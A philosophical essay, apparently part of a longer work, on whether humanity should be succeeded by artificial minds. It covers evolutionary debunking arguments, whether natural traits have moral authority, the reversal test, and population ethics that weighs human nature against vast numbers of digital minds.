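Suppose some repugnance remains after all this. A debunking argument is an attempt to discredit a belief or feeling by explaining why people would have it even if it were mistaken. Here, the explanation is that creatures who let others take their place left fewer descendants than creatures who resisted. We are descended from those who resisted, so replacement would repel us whether or not it was bad. The repugnance is therefore no evidence that replacement is bad.

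Roache and Clarke discuss a more general argument of this kind by Peter Singer, who denies that moral intuitions are data from which we can learn what to do, partly because they evolved to suit life in small groups. They think he goes too far, because they doubt that anyone could form moral beliefs without intuitions. But they agree that an intuition can mislead us outside the conditions it evolved for. For example, disgust at incest probably helped to prevent inbred children, yet people still feel it when the adults involved can't conceive.

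The evolutionary explanation fits repugnance at AI succession less well than it first appears. Natural selection favours creatures that look after themselves and their relatives, and none of our ancestors had to decide whether the species should continue. Selection could explain a man's horror at losing his children or at seeing a rival tribe take his valley, but it doesn't so easily explain why a childless man would mind if humanity ended five hundred years after his death. Perhaps he is extending a feeling that evolved for his tribe. But we also extend sympathy from relatives to strangers, and few people think that makes sympathy for strangers a mistake.

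The argument also assumes that there is a fact about value, independent of our attitudes, that repugnance might fail to track. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that evolution is a problem only for people who believe in such facts. If Williams is right that human beings matter to us and there is no cosmic point of view, there is no such fact for us to get wrong by feeling repugnance, or for a successionist to get wrong by not feeling it.

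The debunking argument also casts doubt on the intuitions of successionists who use it. Shiller relies on the intuition that a couple should choose an embryo without a gene for a painful disease, but we would expect natural selection to produce a wish for healthy children. The belief that pain is bad is equally suspect, because animals that didn't mind injuries tended to die young.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in 2012 that one intuition, the belief that everyone's good matters equally, escapes evolutionary debunking. Natural selection can't easily explain this belief, since selection should have made us favour our families and allies. Kahane replied in 2014 that the belief is of little use alone, because we can't promote everyone's good without knowing what is good for anyone, and our beliefs about that are as open to debunking as our other intuitions.

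A better defence is that we know pain is bad by feeling it. A man with a kidney stone doesn't need to trust an instinct to know his pain is bad. But this shows only that pain is bad for the person who has it. Shiller also relies on the claim that we should create happier minds in place of less happy ones, and nobody can know that by feeling it. If evolution discredits repugnance at replacement, successionists can keep a secure reason to prevent suffering, but they still need to defend the rest of their case.

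Even if repugnance at replacement is reliable, it might support less than bioconservatives want. Kass recalls a friend asking whether, if human beings had always reproduced asexually and someone had just invented sex, he would have to defend asexual reproduction as natural. Kass answered that human life could never have arisen without sex. A similar question about succession would be harder for him to answer. Suppose a civilisation of conscious artificial minds, with centuries of songs and jokes behind it, learned that kinder and happier creatures made of flesh would gradually replace its members. If they shared our values, they would presumably be horrified. Nobody would take their horror as a sign that silicon has special worth, so human horror at replacement is poor evidence that flesh has it. It is better evidence for what Cohen and Williams defended, the value of an existing form of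 life to those who belong to it.

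## Whether evolved traits have moral authority

Natural selection shaped human bodies, lifespans and feelings about replacement. Some bioconservatives treat these traits as a guide to how people should live. Fukuyama, for example, bases rights on what people typically want. Critics object that a trait can be ancient and nearly universal without being worth keeping.

### Following nature

The classic version of this objection comes from *Nature*, a posthumous essay by the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill. He distinguishes two meanings of the word "nature". It can mean everything that exists and happens, including everything people do, or only what happens without deliberate human action.

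In the wide sense of "nature", nobody can avoid following nature. A man crossing a river on a narrow bridge with no parapet obeys the laws of physics whether he keeps his balance or falls in. Studying those laws might help him, but there is no point in telling him to obey them.

Mill thinks that following nature, in the narrow sense of what happens without human intervention, would be irrational and immoral. It would be irrational because all useful action improves on what would have happened by itself, as when people plough fields or wear clothes. It would be immoral because natural events do on a huge scale what we hang or imprison people for doing, so anyone who took them as a model would be the wickedest of men. For example, a hurricane can destroy a season's harvest, and a small chemical change in an edible root can starve a million people.

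Bioconservatives can reply that they take only human nature as their guide, and only some parts of it. Mill answers that we can pick out those parts only by asking which do good, and then we are following the good and not nature. He also thinks that nearly every virtue is a victory over instinct. Fear comes more naturally than courage, and cleanliness has to be learned, since children seem to be fond of dirt. He grants that sympathy is natural and that people are born with the germs of the virtues, but says worse impulses would stifle them without education. He concludes that our duty towards our own nature is "not to follow but to amend it".

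Mill underrates how much good comes naturally, since a toddler may try to comfort a crying friend before anyone has taught him to. But his point about choosing among natural traits doesn't depend on this. Someone who wants to keep parental love and get rid of cruelty needs a reason for treating them differently, and the reason can't be that parental love is natural, because cruelty may be natural too.

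In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that moral writers move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining how. For example, the fact that people rarely live past a hundred doesn't imply that they ought not to, unless we add a premise such as that people ought to live as long as their ancestors did. Facts about human nature can still matter to ethics. That babies die without care is a good reason to care for them, given that we ought to keep them alive. Hume's objection therefore doesn't refute bioconservatism, but bioconservatives must state the premise about value that their argument needs.

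The simplest premise for preserving human nature is that everything in it is good. In *Human nature and enhancement*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan (2008) argues that this is false, because human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones. In a later book he gives the example of a tendency to think badly of outsiders, which some biologists trace to our evolutionary past. If we could weaken this tendency, there might be fewer wars.

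Evolutionary theory explains why we should expect such a mixture. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, point out that natural selection favours traits that spread a creature's genes, whether or not they make its life go well. A capacity for cheating, plunder and cruelty might have helped some of our ancestors have more descendants, but it has been disastrous for human welfare.

According to The New Atlantis, Buchanan has accused his opponents of holding a "rosy pre-Darwinian view" of human nature. This is unfair to Fukuyama, who accepts that we have vices but thinks we can't remove them without damaging our virtues. Buchanan sees no reason to believe that removing some vices would endanger our virtues so much that we must leave those vices alone. They disagree about how human psychology works, and neither needs to claim that evolved traits have moral authority.

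### Species without essences

Biology also gives reason to doubt that there is a human nature to follow. According to an article in New Humanist, Darwin thought it hopeless to look for any part or organ that was "absolutely invariable in form or structure". People had once thought of species as similar to gold, which has an essence in a fairly strict sense because every atom of gold, and nothing else, has 79 protons.

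The philosopher of biology David Hull argued in *On Human Nature* (1986) that anyone who bases ethics on human nature is basing it on "historical happenstance". Natural selection can work only if the members of a species vary, so a set of unvarying traits is very unlikely to define *Homo sapiens*. Even if all living humans shared some set of traits, Hull argued, this would be largely an evolutionary accident.

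Fukuyama's statistical definition avoids part of this criticism, since it requires only that traits be typical. The philosopher Edouard Machery defends a similar notion, which Ramsey (2012) summarises as the traits that most humans share as a result of evolution. Ramsey lists four ways human nature might be useful in debates about enhancement. It might show which traits we can enhance, reveal the risks and benefits of enhancing them, provide a list of natural traits to aim at, or supply new moral principles. Machery's notion could plausibly help with the risks, because a surgeon needs to know how hearts usually work. But a bioconservative needs a moral principle, and it's hard to see how a list of common traits could provide one.

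In *Human nature*, Lewens (2012) argues that the only biologically respectable notion of human nature is a permissive one, which covers whatever dispositions the human species reliably has. By this definition, people have already altered human nature many times, and the concept offers no guidance about enhancement. He recommends that people stop mentioning human nature in these debates, because when they use the term they are tempted to think of it as an essence again.

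People who don't support enhancement can use this biology too. Powell (2012), in *Human nature and respect for the evolutionarily given*, argues that it is an equal problem for critics who assume that each of us has a "given" biological potential that human interference distorts. A girl's height depends on her diet as well as her genes, and no single diet reveals her true height.

Bioconservatives can still draw some support from Hull's own view of species. He thought of a species as a lineage, more like a single long-lived individual than a class of things with a common property. On that view, people are human because of their ancestry, as people are members of a family, and an artificial mind would not belong to the species however closely it resembled us. Human ancestry easily passes the sharing test, but we can't learn from biology whether it matters that a lineage continues.

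### The reversal tests

Even people who accept that evolution has no moral authority may feel that our traits are about right. Bostrom and Ord suspect that this feeling often comes from status quo bias, which they define as an inappropriate preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. It would be a strange coincidence if most people in both groups already had the service that suited them.

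The reversal test is a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing a trait would have bad consequences overall, we ask whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they say yes, they need to explain why the present level is better than any nearby level. Bostrom and Ord picture a graph of how good the consequences would be at each level of the trait. The curve may have a few local optima, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Most points are not local optima, so without a special reason we shouldn't expect the present level to be one.

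Human lifespan is a good test case. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, Kass's council worried that a very long life might be worth less because its end would seem so distant. It acknowledged that this might be a reason to reverse some of the past century's gains in life expectancy, but said it would not favour doing so. It also denied that the present average was ideal. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council then dropped the subject.

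Suppose healthy people now live to about 80, and someone thinks living to either 60 or 100 would be worse. Kass's praise of a limited life doesn't explain why 80 is best. If knowing that time is short makes us serious, people who expected to die at 60 should be more serious still. Evolution is also unlikely to have found the best age, since a lifespan that suited reproduction among hunter-gatherers need not suit us. Schools, careers and pensions would have to change if people lived to 100, but that disruption would happen once, while people would keep gaining the extra years. Jonas's point that the old must make room for newcomers is a better answer, but it also requires an explanation of why the present rate of turnover is better than a faster one.

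The double reversal test is a harder challenge for someone who defends a lifespan of 80 years. In its scenario, a pollutant gets into the water and will make everyone age faster and die at 60. Scientists have a safe treatment that permanently slows ageing by just enough to cancel the effect. Almost everyone would want it, and people go on living to 80. Many years later the pollutant is about to disappear. Because the treatment is permanent, people will now live to 100 unless they do something about it. The defender then has to say whether people should take up heavy smoking to keep their lives at the old length.

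If they shouldn't, then it is good for them to live to 100, and Bostrom and Ord infer that the treatment would have been good even if nobody had polluted the water. The advantage of this version is that someone who refuses to smoke has already weighed the difficulty of adjusting to longer lives and the risk of unpleasant surprises, which are much the same in both cases.

Smoking makes the choice too easy, since it causes painful illness as well as early death. A fairer example would be an otherwise harmless drug that restored the old pace of ageing. A few people who value mortality might take it on principle, but most people who say that 80 years are enough probably would not. Bostrom and Ord also admit that they are comparing only consequences. Someone who sees a moral difference between lengthening our lives and allowing them to lengthen can still treat the two cases differently.

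The tests don't favour every change. If everyone became four inches taller, we would need new doors and clothes and gain very little, so it is reasonable to prefer our present height. Bostrom and Ord also allow that Sandel may pass, because he objects to parents having more control over their children's traits and seems to think they should have less than they have now.

### Replacement is not a change of degree

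To apply the test to AI succession, we first need a quantity that could go up or down. One candidate is the proportion of the world's people who are artificial, but that is currently zero, so we can't ask whether a lower figure would be worse. Someone can also think the best value lies at the end of a range without having status quo bias, as people do when they think the best number of murders is zero.

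Bostrom and Ord concede that, even for ordinary traits, the test is less conclusive about very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they think, and that defenders of the status quo can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked.

We could instead reverse the replacement and ask whether a civilisation of artificial minds should be replaced by better biological creatures. Someone who rejects both replacements favours whoever already exists. But Bostrom and Ord count this preference as a bias only if it is inappropriate, and Cohen defends a bias towards existing valuable things. Showing that the preference is a mistake therefore takes a separate argument, since the reversal shows only that a person has it.

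The double reversal test is more relevant to a slow transformation. Bostrom and Ord imagine a series of poisonings, each of which would lower people's intelligence if they did not take a permanent treatment. When each poison clears, the treatment leaves them more intelligent than before. By the end they are far more intelligent than people are today, and it is hard to say which treatment they should have refused. The same series could be run for memory or lifespan until the result was posthuman. A bioconservative can reply that a series of good decisions may still add up to a loss, as when a man sells off his grandfather's library one book at a time, each for a fair price.

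### Good for the kind of creature it is

Some philosophers deny that facts about a living thing's nature are separate from facts about its good. Groll and Lott defend this view in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, drawing on Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson. They agree with Buchanan that if human nature is just a set of common traits, nothing follows about what we should do. But they think we can't list those traits without relying on a different idea, which they call human form.

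Buchanan defines human nature partly by what most *mature* human beings are like. Maturity isn't defined by what usually happens, since only a few of the thousands of mayflies that hatch reach adulthood. Birds near Chernobyl have smaller brains than other birds of their kind. If radiation covered the Earth, all such birds might have small brains, but they would still be stunted. To call them stunted, we need an idea of how birds of that kind develop when nothing interferes.

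Thompson argues that we need the idea of a form of life to recognise what any living thing is doing. Cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but self-maintenance in a human body, and we understand the difference because we know how amoebas and humans live. We express this kind of knowledge in sentences such as "the tiger has four legs". That sentence is not a statistic, because it would remain true even if disease left every living tiger with three legs. It would then imply that every tiger was missing a leg. For Foot and Thompson, the description of a form of life is also the standard for judging its members.

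Groll and Lott add that this standard determines what is good *for* a creature as well as what makes it a good specimen. A mountain stream is good for a salmon and bad for a human baby, because only the salmon can do there what its kind does. If they are right, Hume's gap closes for living things, and we have some reason to keep something because it belongs to human form.

Lewens objects that such natures have no basis in biological fact. Groll and Lott reply that biologists can't identify hunting or breathing without them. This is a good reply about description, but Groll and Lott have more trouble saying what belongs to human form. They exclude bias against outsiders, arguing that a bias is by definition a failure to judge properly. But we could describe the same behaviour neutrally, as trusting neighbours more readily than strangers. To decide whether this is part of human form or a malfunction,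 we would probably have to ask whether it is good for people. That supports Buchanan's claim that we evaluate human nature by a conception of the good we already have.

The view is also less conservative than it sounds. A deer's skin is easy to pierce as a side effect of being flexible enough for quick movement, and a deer with skin both flexible and tough would be better off. Groll and Lott would let us remove human weaknesses that are only side effects in this way. They are more careful about removing the risk of heartbreak, since nobody could love without it. They even allow changes to the form itself, because a tiger that could run at 150 miles an hour might be better at living as a tiger.

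They object to radical change. A tiger that could do philosophy would differ so much from other tigers that it would be a new kind of creature, which they call a "phiger". Philosophy might be good for phigers, but it makes no sense to say that becoming a phiger would be good for a tiger. This is a serious objection to transhumanists who expect to benefit from becoming a different kind of creature. Shiller can accept it, because he never says that replacement would be good for *us*. Natural goodness concerns what is good for human beings if there are any. It gives no reason to make sure that there are always human beings, just as the fact that sunshine is good for a cactus gives no reason to make sure that there are always cacti.

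The idea of natural goodness also supports Glannon's doubt that we could rank successors' lives against ours. Eyesight that is excellent for a mouse would be poor for a hawk, and the standards for a good life may also differ between kinds. But a creature in constant agony is worse off than one that is enjoying itself, whatever kinds they belong to.

### When evolved systems are hard to improve

Brendan Foht makes a more modest argument that gives evolution no moral authority. In a reply to Buchanan that appears in The Dish's *Should We Hack Our Biology?* (2012), he compares human biology to an old society. Conservatives who oppose social engineering think a society's customs contain knowledge that people gathered slowly, and that attempts to redesign society have gone badly. They think this without believing that a master engineer designed it. Biology is far more complex than society, so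 Foht doubts that we would do better at redesigning it.

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) think there is some truth in this. Medicine often harms people even when doctors are only trying to repair the body, and improving a healthy body should be harder. They therefore recommend asking why, if a proposed enhancement is such a good idea, we have not already evolved that way. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge and discuss three kinds of answer that would justify going ahead.

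Conditions have changed since human traits evolved. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. A brain that used even more would have been dangerous for people who were often short of food, but many people today would like to burn more calories.

Another answer is that we value things other than having more descendants. Suppose a drug made people more compassionate. Our ancestors might have left fewer children if they had been more compassionate, because they would have made less convincing threats of revenge and spared enemies who came back to fight again. That would explain why we are not kinder already, but it is no reason for us to refuse the drug.

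Natural selection may also have been unable to produce the trait, or may not have had time to. It cannot make a titanium skeleton. It may be unable to get rid of the appendix, because shrinking it gradually would make it more prone to infection. Even a useful mutation spreads slowly. One that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from one person in ten thousand to half the population.

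If none of these answers applies, Bostrom and Sandberg expect the enhancement to fail or backfire. If nobody knows why we have a trait, they advise great caution unless there is other good evidence, such as long experience with the treatment. Drugs that reduce the need for sleep are an example. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful, but it also has functions that scientists poorly understand.

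This is a sensible way to decide when to trust evolved traits, and it doesn't favour humans over artificial minds in principle. Natural selection could not have made silicon chips, so the fact that no animal has them is not evidence that they would be bad for a mind. Building a new mind from scratch also leaves the human body alone. The risk is the one Fukuyama warned about, that a new combination of emotions would have unforeseen results. That is a strong reason to let artificial minds live beside us for a long time before relying on them to carry on without us, though it would become much weaker once they had built up a record of their own.

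### Valuable without being a guide

Human nature could be valuable without being the source of our values or the standard by which we judge them. Similarly, a cathedral with a magnificent nave may be well worth preserving even if a medieval bishop built it to show off his wealth, one of its chapels is hideous, and studying its floor plan won't teach anyone how to live.

Buchanan distinguishes the fear that altering human nature is bad in itself from the fear that without human nature we would have no way to tell what is good. His reply to the second fear is convincing, because we criticise human nature all the time. His reply to the first is that human nature has bad parts, and that we could remove some of them without doing too much harm to the rest. This justifies changing the bad parts, but it is not much of an argument for AI succession, which would remove the good parts as well.

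The evolutionary origin of human traits doesn't count against their value either. Bostrom and Sandberg mention that musical talent may have evolved partly because it attracted mates, but knowing this doesn't make music less enjoyable.

The objection is strongest against bioconservatives who want to keep a trait because it is natural or typical. Fukuyama reasons this way when he derives rights from typical human wants, and so does anyone who thinks that our present lifespan must be the right one. Part of Jonas's argument is also vulnerable, because he needs a further premise to get from the fact that living things cling to life to the conclusion that they ought to go on existing. Believers who infer God's wishes from how human bodies work face Mill's question of which parts to copy, though those who rely on scripture do not.

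Other bioconservative arguments do not depend on evolved traits having moral authority. Habermas worries about the power that designers have over the people they design, which would be just as troubling if our genes had not come from evolution. MacIntyre's defence of dependence holds to the extent that we can see, without appealing to evolution, why it is good for a father to teach his daughter to read, for example. Cohen and Williams claim only that we may value what we are.

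Mill's objection also applies to successionists such as Verdon, whose appeal to the direction of the universe is another way of telling people to follow nature.

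## Weighing human nature against vast numbers of digital minds

Successionists can accept that human nature has final value, meaning that it is worth keeping for its own sake, and still recommend replacing humans with digital minds. Similarly, a town might be right to cut down an old orchard to build a hospital, even if the orchard is valuable for its own sake. Successionists would have to show that the welfare of digital minds, which run on computers and may have experiences of their own, would matter more than what vanished with the last human being. The obvious way to argue this is to add up lives, since there could be an enormous number of digital minds.

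Adding up lives assumes the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being. As Greaves explains in *Population axiology*, the value of a population is the number of people multiplied by their average well-being, on a scale where zero marks the point at which a life becomes worth living. A village of 100 people at level 50 scores 5,000, while a city of 10,000 people at level 1 scores 10,000, so the city counts as better even though its people's lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this result the Repugnant Conclusion, and many reject the total view because of it. But judging populations by their average well-being is no better, because it can make it better to add a few people in misery than a large number whose lives are good but below average.

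### The sum

Bostrom estimates that computers could run at least 10^58 human-like lives. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, which appears online as *How big is the cosmic endowment* (Bostrom, 2014), he imagines a civilisation that sends self-copying probes to every star it can reach before the expansion of the universe puts the rest out of range. It surrounds the stars with solar collectors and uses the power to run computers, which could perform at least 10^85 operations before the stars burn out. Simulating a human brain through a hundred years of experience might take about 10^27 operations, and dividing 10^85 by 10^27 gives 10^58 lives.

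Suppose that ten billion people live on Earth in every century for the next billion years, which is roughly how long the planet will support life. A billion years is ten million centuries, so there would be 10^10 × 10^7, or 10^17, human lives. The 10^58 digital lives would outnumber them by a factor of 10^41. If all these lives were equally happy, each human life would need more than 10^41 times the value of a digital one for the human future to be better. If each digital mind had only a millionth of a human's well-being, the multiplier would still be 10^35.

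It's hard to believe that being human could add so much value. Someone might reasonably save one human stranger rather than two equally kind digital people, or perhaps even ten. But someone who valued the stranger 10^41 times as highly as a digital person would let a trillion digital people die to save the stranger, without finding the decision close.

The comparison is unfair to humans, though, because it assumes that digital minds settle every star within reach while humans stay on Earth. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, also cites Bostrom's estimate that biological humans could live at least 10^35 lives if they settled space, which lowers the multiplier to 10^23. If both stay on Earth, Newberry calculates that 1 per cent of the planet's sunlight could support about 140 trillion digital minds, assuming each used roughly as much power as a human brain. That is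 about 13,000 for each of eleven billion humans, down from a multiplier of about 10^41 in the original comparison. Newberry also stresses that Bostrom was counting lives that could exist, and puts the expected number at around 10^30.

The sum also counts the value of being human once for each human life, so two humans have twice as much of it as one. But the value of human nature might not grow with the number of humans. Cohen's college is worth keeping whether it has forty fellows or sixty, and if what matters is humanity's survival, a few million people might preserve most of that value. It is even harder to believe that the survival of a few million people could outweigh 10^58 lives, but preserving them would also require giving up far less.

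One reason to distrust the total view is that it threatens humanity's usual ethical priority even without digital minds. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) note that there are about 10^19 insects. If each can feel a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a person, insects together have as much at stake as ten trillion people, over a thousand times the world's population. Their welfare might then be our highest ethical priority. One of the two is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather reject or qualify any principle that implies this.

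Most people will agree with the second author about insects. But if they put humans first because of our superior abilities, they again have no reason to put us ahead of artificial minds with greater abilities. A bioconservative who wants to resist the sum without appealing to those abilities has to change how the values are combined.

### Priority over any amount of welfare

Some goods seem too important to trade for any quantity of lesser ones. Killing a child to put on a fireworks display would be wrong no matter how many people enjoyed it. A bioconservative could similarly claim that the existence of humanity has priority over any amount of digital welfare. On that view, even 10^58 happy digital minds would not justify the loss of humanity.

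Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, defends the view that enough wonderful lives are better than any number of lives barely worth living, which would let us avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. This priority depends on how good the lives are, so it doesn't favour humans over successors whose lives are just as good. It might favour the successors if their lives were far better than ours.

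The main problem with giving humans priority over digital minds arises when the differences between them are gradual. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, argues that views of this kind imply either that some good life is better than any number of slightly worse ones, or that a great many populations can't be ranked against each other. A similar problem arises for lives that are slightly less human. A series of populations could start with ordinary people and end with wholly digital minds, with a chip replacing a few hundred more of each person's brain cells at every step. If humans have priority, it seems that at some point in the series, replacing a few hundred cells causes a loss that no number of extra happy lives could make up for. Thornley finds an analogous dilemma for views on which a large enough quantity can always make up for lower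 quality, so this is not a decisive reason to give up priority.

I would be more worried about what priority implies under uncertainty.

If humanity had absolute priority over digital minds, reducing the risk of human extinction by even one chance in a trillion would justify any sacrifice of digital welfare, including the torture of existing minds. Nobody should accept that, so a defensible version would have to be narrower, perhaps giving humanity priority only over the happiness of minds not yet created.

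### Diminishing returns

A library gains more from its first recording of a symphony than from its tenth. If additional lives of the same kind also add less and less value, the first billion humans add a great deal and the last of 10^58 digital minds adds almost none, so the best future contains both humans and digital minds.

The best split of resources between humans and digital minds depends on how quickly the value of extra welfare in each group diminishes. Suppose that digital minds get *k* times as much welfare as humans from the same resources, and that each group contributes the square root of its total welfare to the value of the world. If humans get a fraction *h* of the resources, the total value is proportional to √*h* + √(*k*(1 − *h*)), which is highest when *h* is 1/(*k* + 1). When *k* is 10,000, humans should get about 0.01 per cent of the resources.

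When *k* is 10^23, humans should get only about 10^−23 of everything. But Bostrom's figures imply about 10^20 reachable stars, so this share is a thousandth of one star's output. That is still about two million times the energy that sustains all life on Earth. If we use logarithms instead of square roots, *k* drops out and humans should get half of everything. The share depends enormously on the choice of curve, and it's hard to see how anyone could show that one curve is right.

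Diminishing returns would at least explain why Shiller might keep a village of humans but not a billion. Their main drawback is that they make the value of a life depend on how many others of its kind there are. A digital woman who came late in history might have close friends, work she loved and a hundred good years, yet her life would add almost nothing to the value of the world, while an identical life near the beginning would have added much more.

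The same rule should not apply to suffering, or the trillionth tortured mind would hardly matter. But if only happiness has diminishing returns, a large enough population with one miserable life in every million would be bad overall, because the misery would keep adding up after additional happiness had almost stopped adding value. The rule also requires a way to decide which kinds of minds are counted separately. If humans and digital minds each get their own curve, the rule's defenders need to explain why Danes and Norwegians don't.

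### People who never exist

If we never create the 10^58 digital people, none of them will exist to be disappointed. On what philosophers call person-affecting views, morality is about making people happy and gives us no reason to create more happy people, so the happiness these digital people could have does not weigh against preserving human nature.

On these views, the welfare of the 10^17 future humans doesn't count either, since nobody is harmed if those humans never exist. But a bioconservative who thinks humanity has final value can accept this, because with no welfare to count on either side, even a small amount of final value would decide the matter.

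The main objection to such a view is that a strict version would give us no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change, as Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. This is the non-identity problem again, since our policies affect who will be born. Shulman and Bostrom think most people would therefore prefer a milder version that gives existing people extra weight. But if future lives count at all, a modest extra weight for eight billion people makes little difference against 10^58 future lives.

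Neutrality about creating people is also hard to state consistently. Suppose that adding a happy girl to the world makes it neither better nor worse, and that the same would be true if her life were even happier. If "neither better nor worse" means "equally good", her two possible lives must be equally good, but the happier one is plainly better. Defenders of neutrality therefore have to say that a world with her and a world without her can't be precisely compared.

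Many people who are neutral about creating happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. On this view, a vast digital population looks dangerous. Even if only one in a million of the 10^58 minds had a life not worth living, there would be 10^52 such lives, and the happiness of the others might not count in favour of creating the population.

Each of these replies has a serious drawback, but so does the total view. OOC DTP's *Elliott Thornley publishes two papers on population axiology* summarises Thornley's argument that every possible ranking of population prospects has at least one counterintuitive implication. Bioconservatives therefore can't be expected to find a reply with no drawbacks.

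### Minds that gain more than we do

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that gains so much from any sacrifice that a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might build something similar, which they call a "super-beneficiary" because it is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources.

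"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine ways digital minds could get more well-being than humans from the same resources. For example, if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A computer can also copy an adult mind immediately, whereas humans need nine months to produce "a drooling baby". A mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.

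Other methods improve the experiences themselves. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. A designer could make pleasures as intense as the worst pains. If well-being means getting what one wants, a designer could instead build minds whose wants are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that there be at least fourteen stars.

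*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper it responds to seems to confuse a single being outweighing a human with many beings outweighing a human together. If digital minds differ from us only in being easy to copy, each has no stronger a claim than a human, and they outweigh us only as a group. The distinction matters because many people would accept that a lifeboat should rescue five strangers before one, but not that it should rescue an ecstatic stranger before an ordinary one.

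The fourteen-stars example also raises a difficulty for successionists. Successors who shared our values would want friendship, discovery and perhaps a garden, all of which take more computing than a mind that is content as long as the stars exist. If humans should give way to whoever gets the most welfare from a given amount of energy, those successors should in turn give way to minds that need less energy for the same welfare. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to have a similar effect, with owners frequently erasing obsolete minds to make room for more productive ones. Successors who cared about their own way of life would have the same reason we do to reject the principle.

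### Leaving humans a share

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They do not recommend giving everything to super-beneficiaries. Measured by total welfare, the compromise is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be more than 90 per cent as good by ordinary human standards as giving everything to humans, because the total would be so large. With 10^20 stars to share, humans' 0.01 per cent would be 10^16 stars, or about a hundred thousand galaxies the size of the Milky Way.

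Preserving human nature conflicts sharply with digital welfare only if digital minds must replace humans entirely. A bioconservative who wants humanity to continue could be satisfied with a tiny fraction of the resources, leaving nearly all the rest for digital minds. Even on Earth, Newberry's 140 trillion digital minds would use only 1 per cent of the sunlight.

A strict believer in the total view would still object and want the last star too, because by Bostrom's figures even one star in 10^20 could support 10^38 digital lives, far more than the 10^17 humans who might live beside it. But if demanding everything made failure even slightly more likely, for example by starting a war with the humans, the expected loss could easily exceed the 0.01 per cent they hoped to gain. Someone unsure whether the total view was true would have another reason to compromise.

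The agreement would be harder to keep than to make. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a government that pays everyone a basic income. If digital minds qualify and can copy themselves quickly, the money soon runs out, or each payment shrinks below what a human needs to live. Digital minds could also outvote humans on every question, including who owns what.

Some restrictions might be fair to both humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would limit how many they could have, so we may also limit how much digital minds copy themselves. Someone who copied herself before an election might have to share her one vote with the copies.

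Another way to protect humans is to design digital minds that want to protect them. Habermas would object to choosing another person's loyalties before she exists. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since it may have no natural ones they could leave unchanged, and that a light attachment to humans need not interfere with the rest of its life. Their reply is more persuasive if the mind can later question the attachment, but humans would then be less secure.

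### Creating minds and harming them

The value of human nature is a much better reason not to create digital minds than to harm existing ones. A couple may decide against a third child because they like their family as it is, but it would be wrong to abandon a third child for that reason. Similarly, humanity might choose not to fill the galaxy with digital people because it wants to preserve a human world, but if a million of them already lived here, it would be wrong to switch them off for that purpose.

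The philosopher Nicholas Agar, whose argument Shulman and Bostrom discuss, sees this as a reason not to create beings with greater moral status and capacity for well-being than ours. Once they existed, they might have a stronger claim to resources than we do. Person-affecting views would then count their interests, because they could be harmed. A bioconservative who accepts this should care most about decisions made before such minds exist.

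The distinction also protects humans. Creating happy digital minds is at best a benefit, and most people think it is wrong to kill or dispossess someone to benefit others. Shulman and Bostrom note that under many non-utilitarian theories, giving our own possessions to super-beneficiaries would be admirable but not required, and giving away other people's would be forbidden.

The calculation also compares only how good the outcomes are, and people don't always have to bring about the better outcome. A nurse may spend her savings on her daughter's music lessons even if a clinic abroad could do more good with the money. Humans might likewise be permitted to keep a human world while admitting that a digital one would contain more welfare, without having to believe that a human life is worth 10^41 digital ones.

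That permission might have a limit, since the nurse should probably give up the lessons if the money would save a city. If failing to create a happy person were as serious as letting one die, 10^58 lives would surely exceed the limit. But most people believe that failing to create someone is far less serious, and if they are right, the permission is much more likely to hold.

A duty to favour humans is harder to defend. Someone who says that we *must* keep the world mostly human has to explain why the more populous alternative would be worse, or whom it would wrong. A duty to keep some humans in existence needs much less justification, because fulfilling it would take so little from digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom, like Savulescu, worry that privileging humans might resemble racism.

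### Whether digital minds would feel anything

If digital minds have no experiences, the 10^58 lives may contain no welfare to count. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The experts put the chance that someone would create one at 20 per cent by 2030 and 65 per cent by 2100. These are informed guesses, since there is no agreed test for consciousness, and people who study digital minds may be more inclined than others to think them possible.

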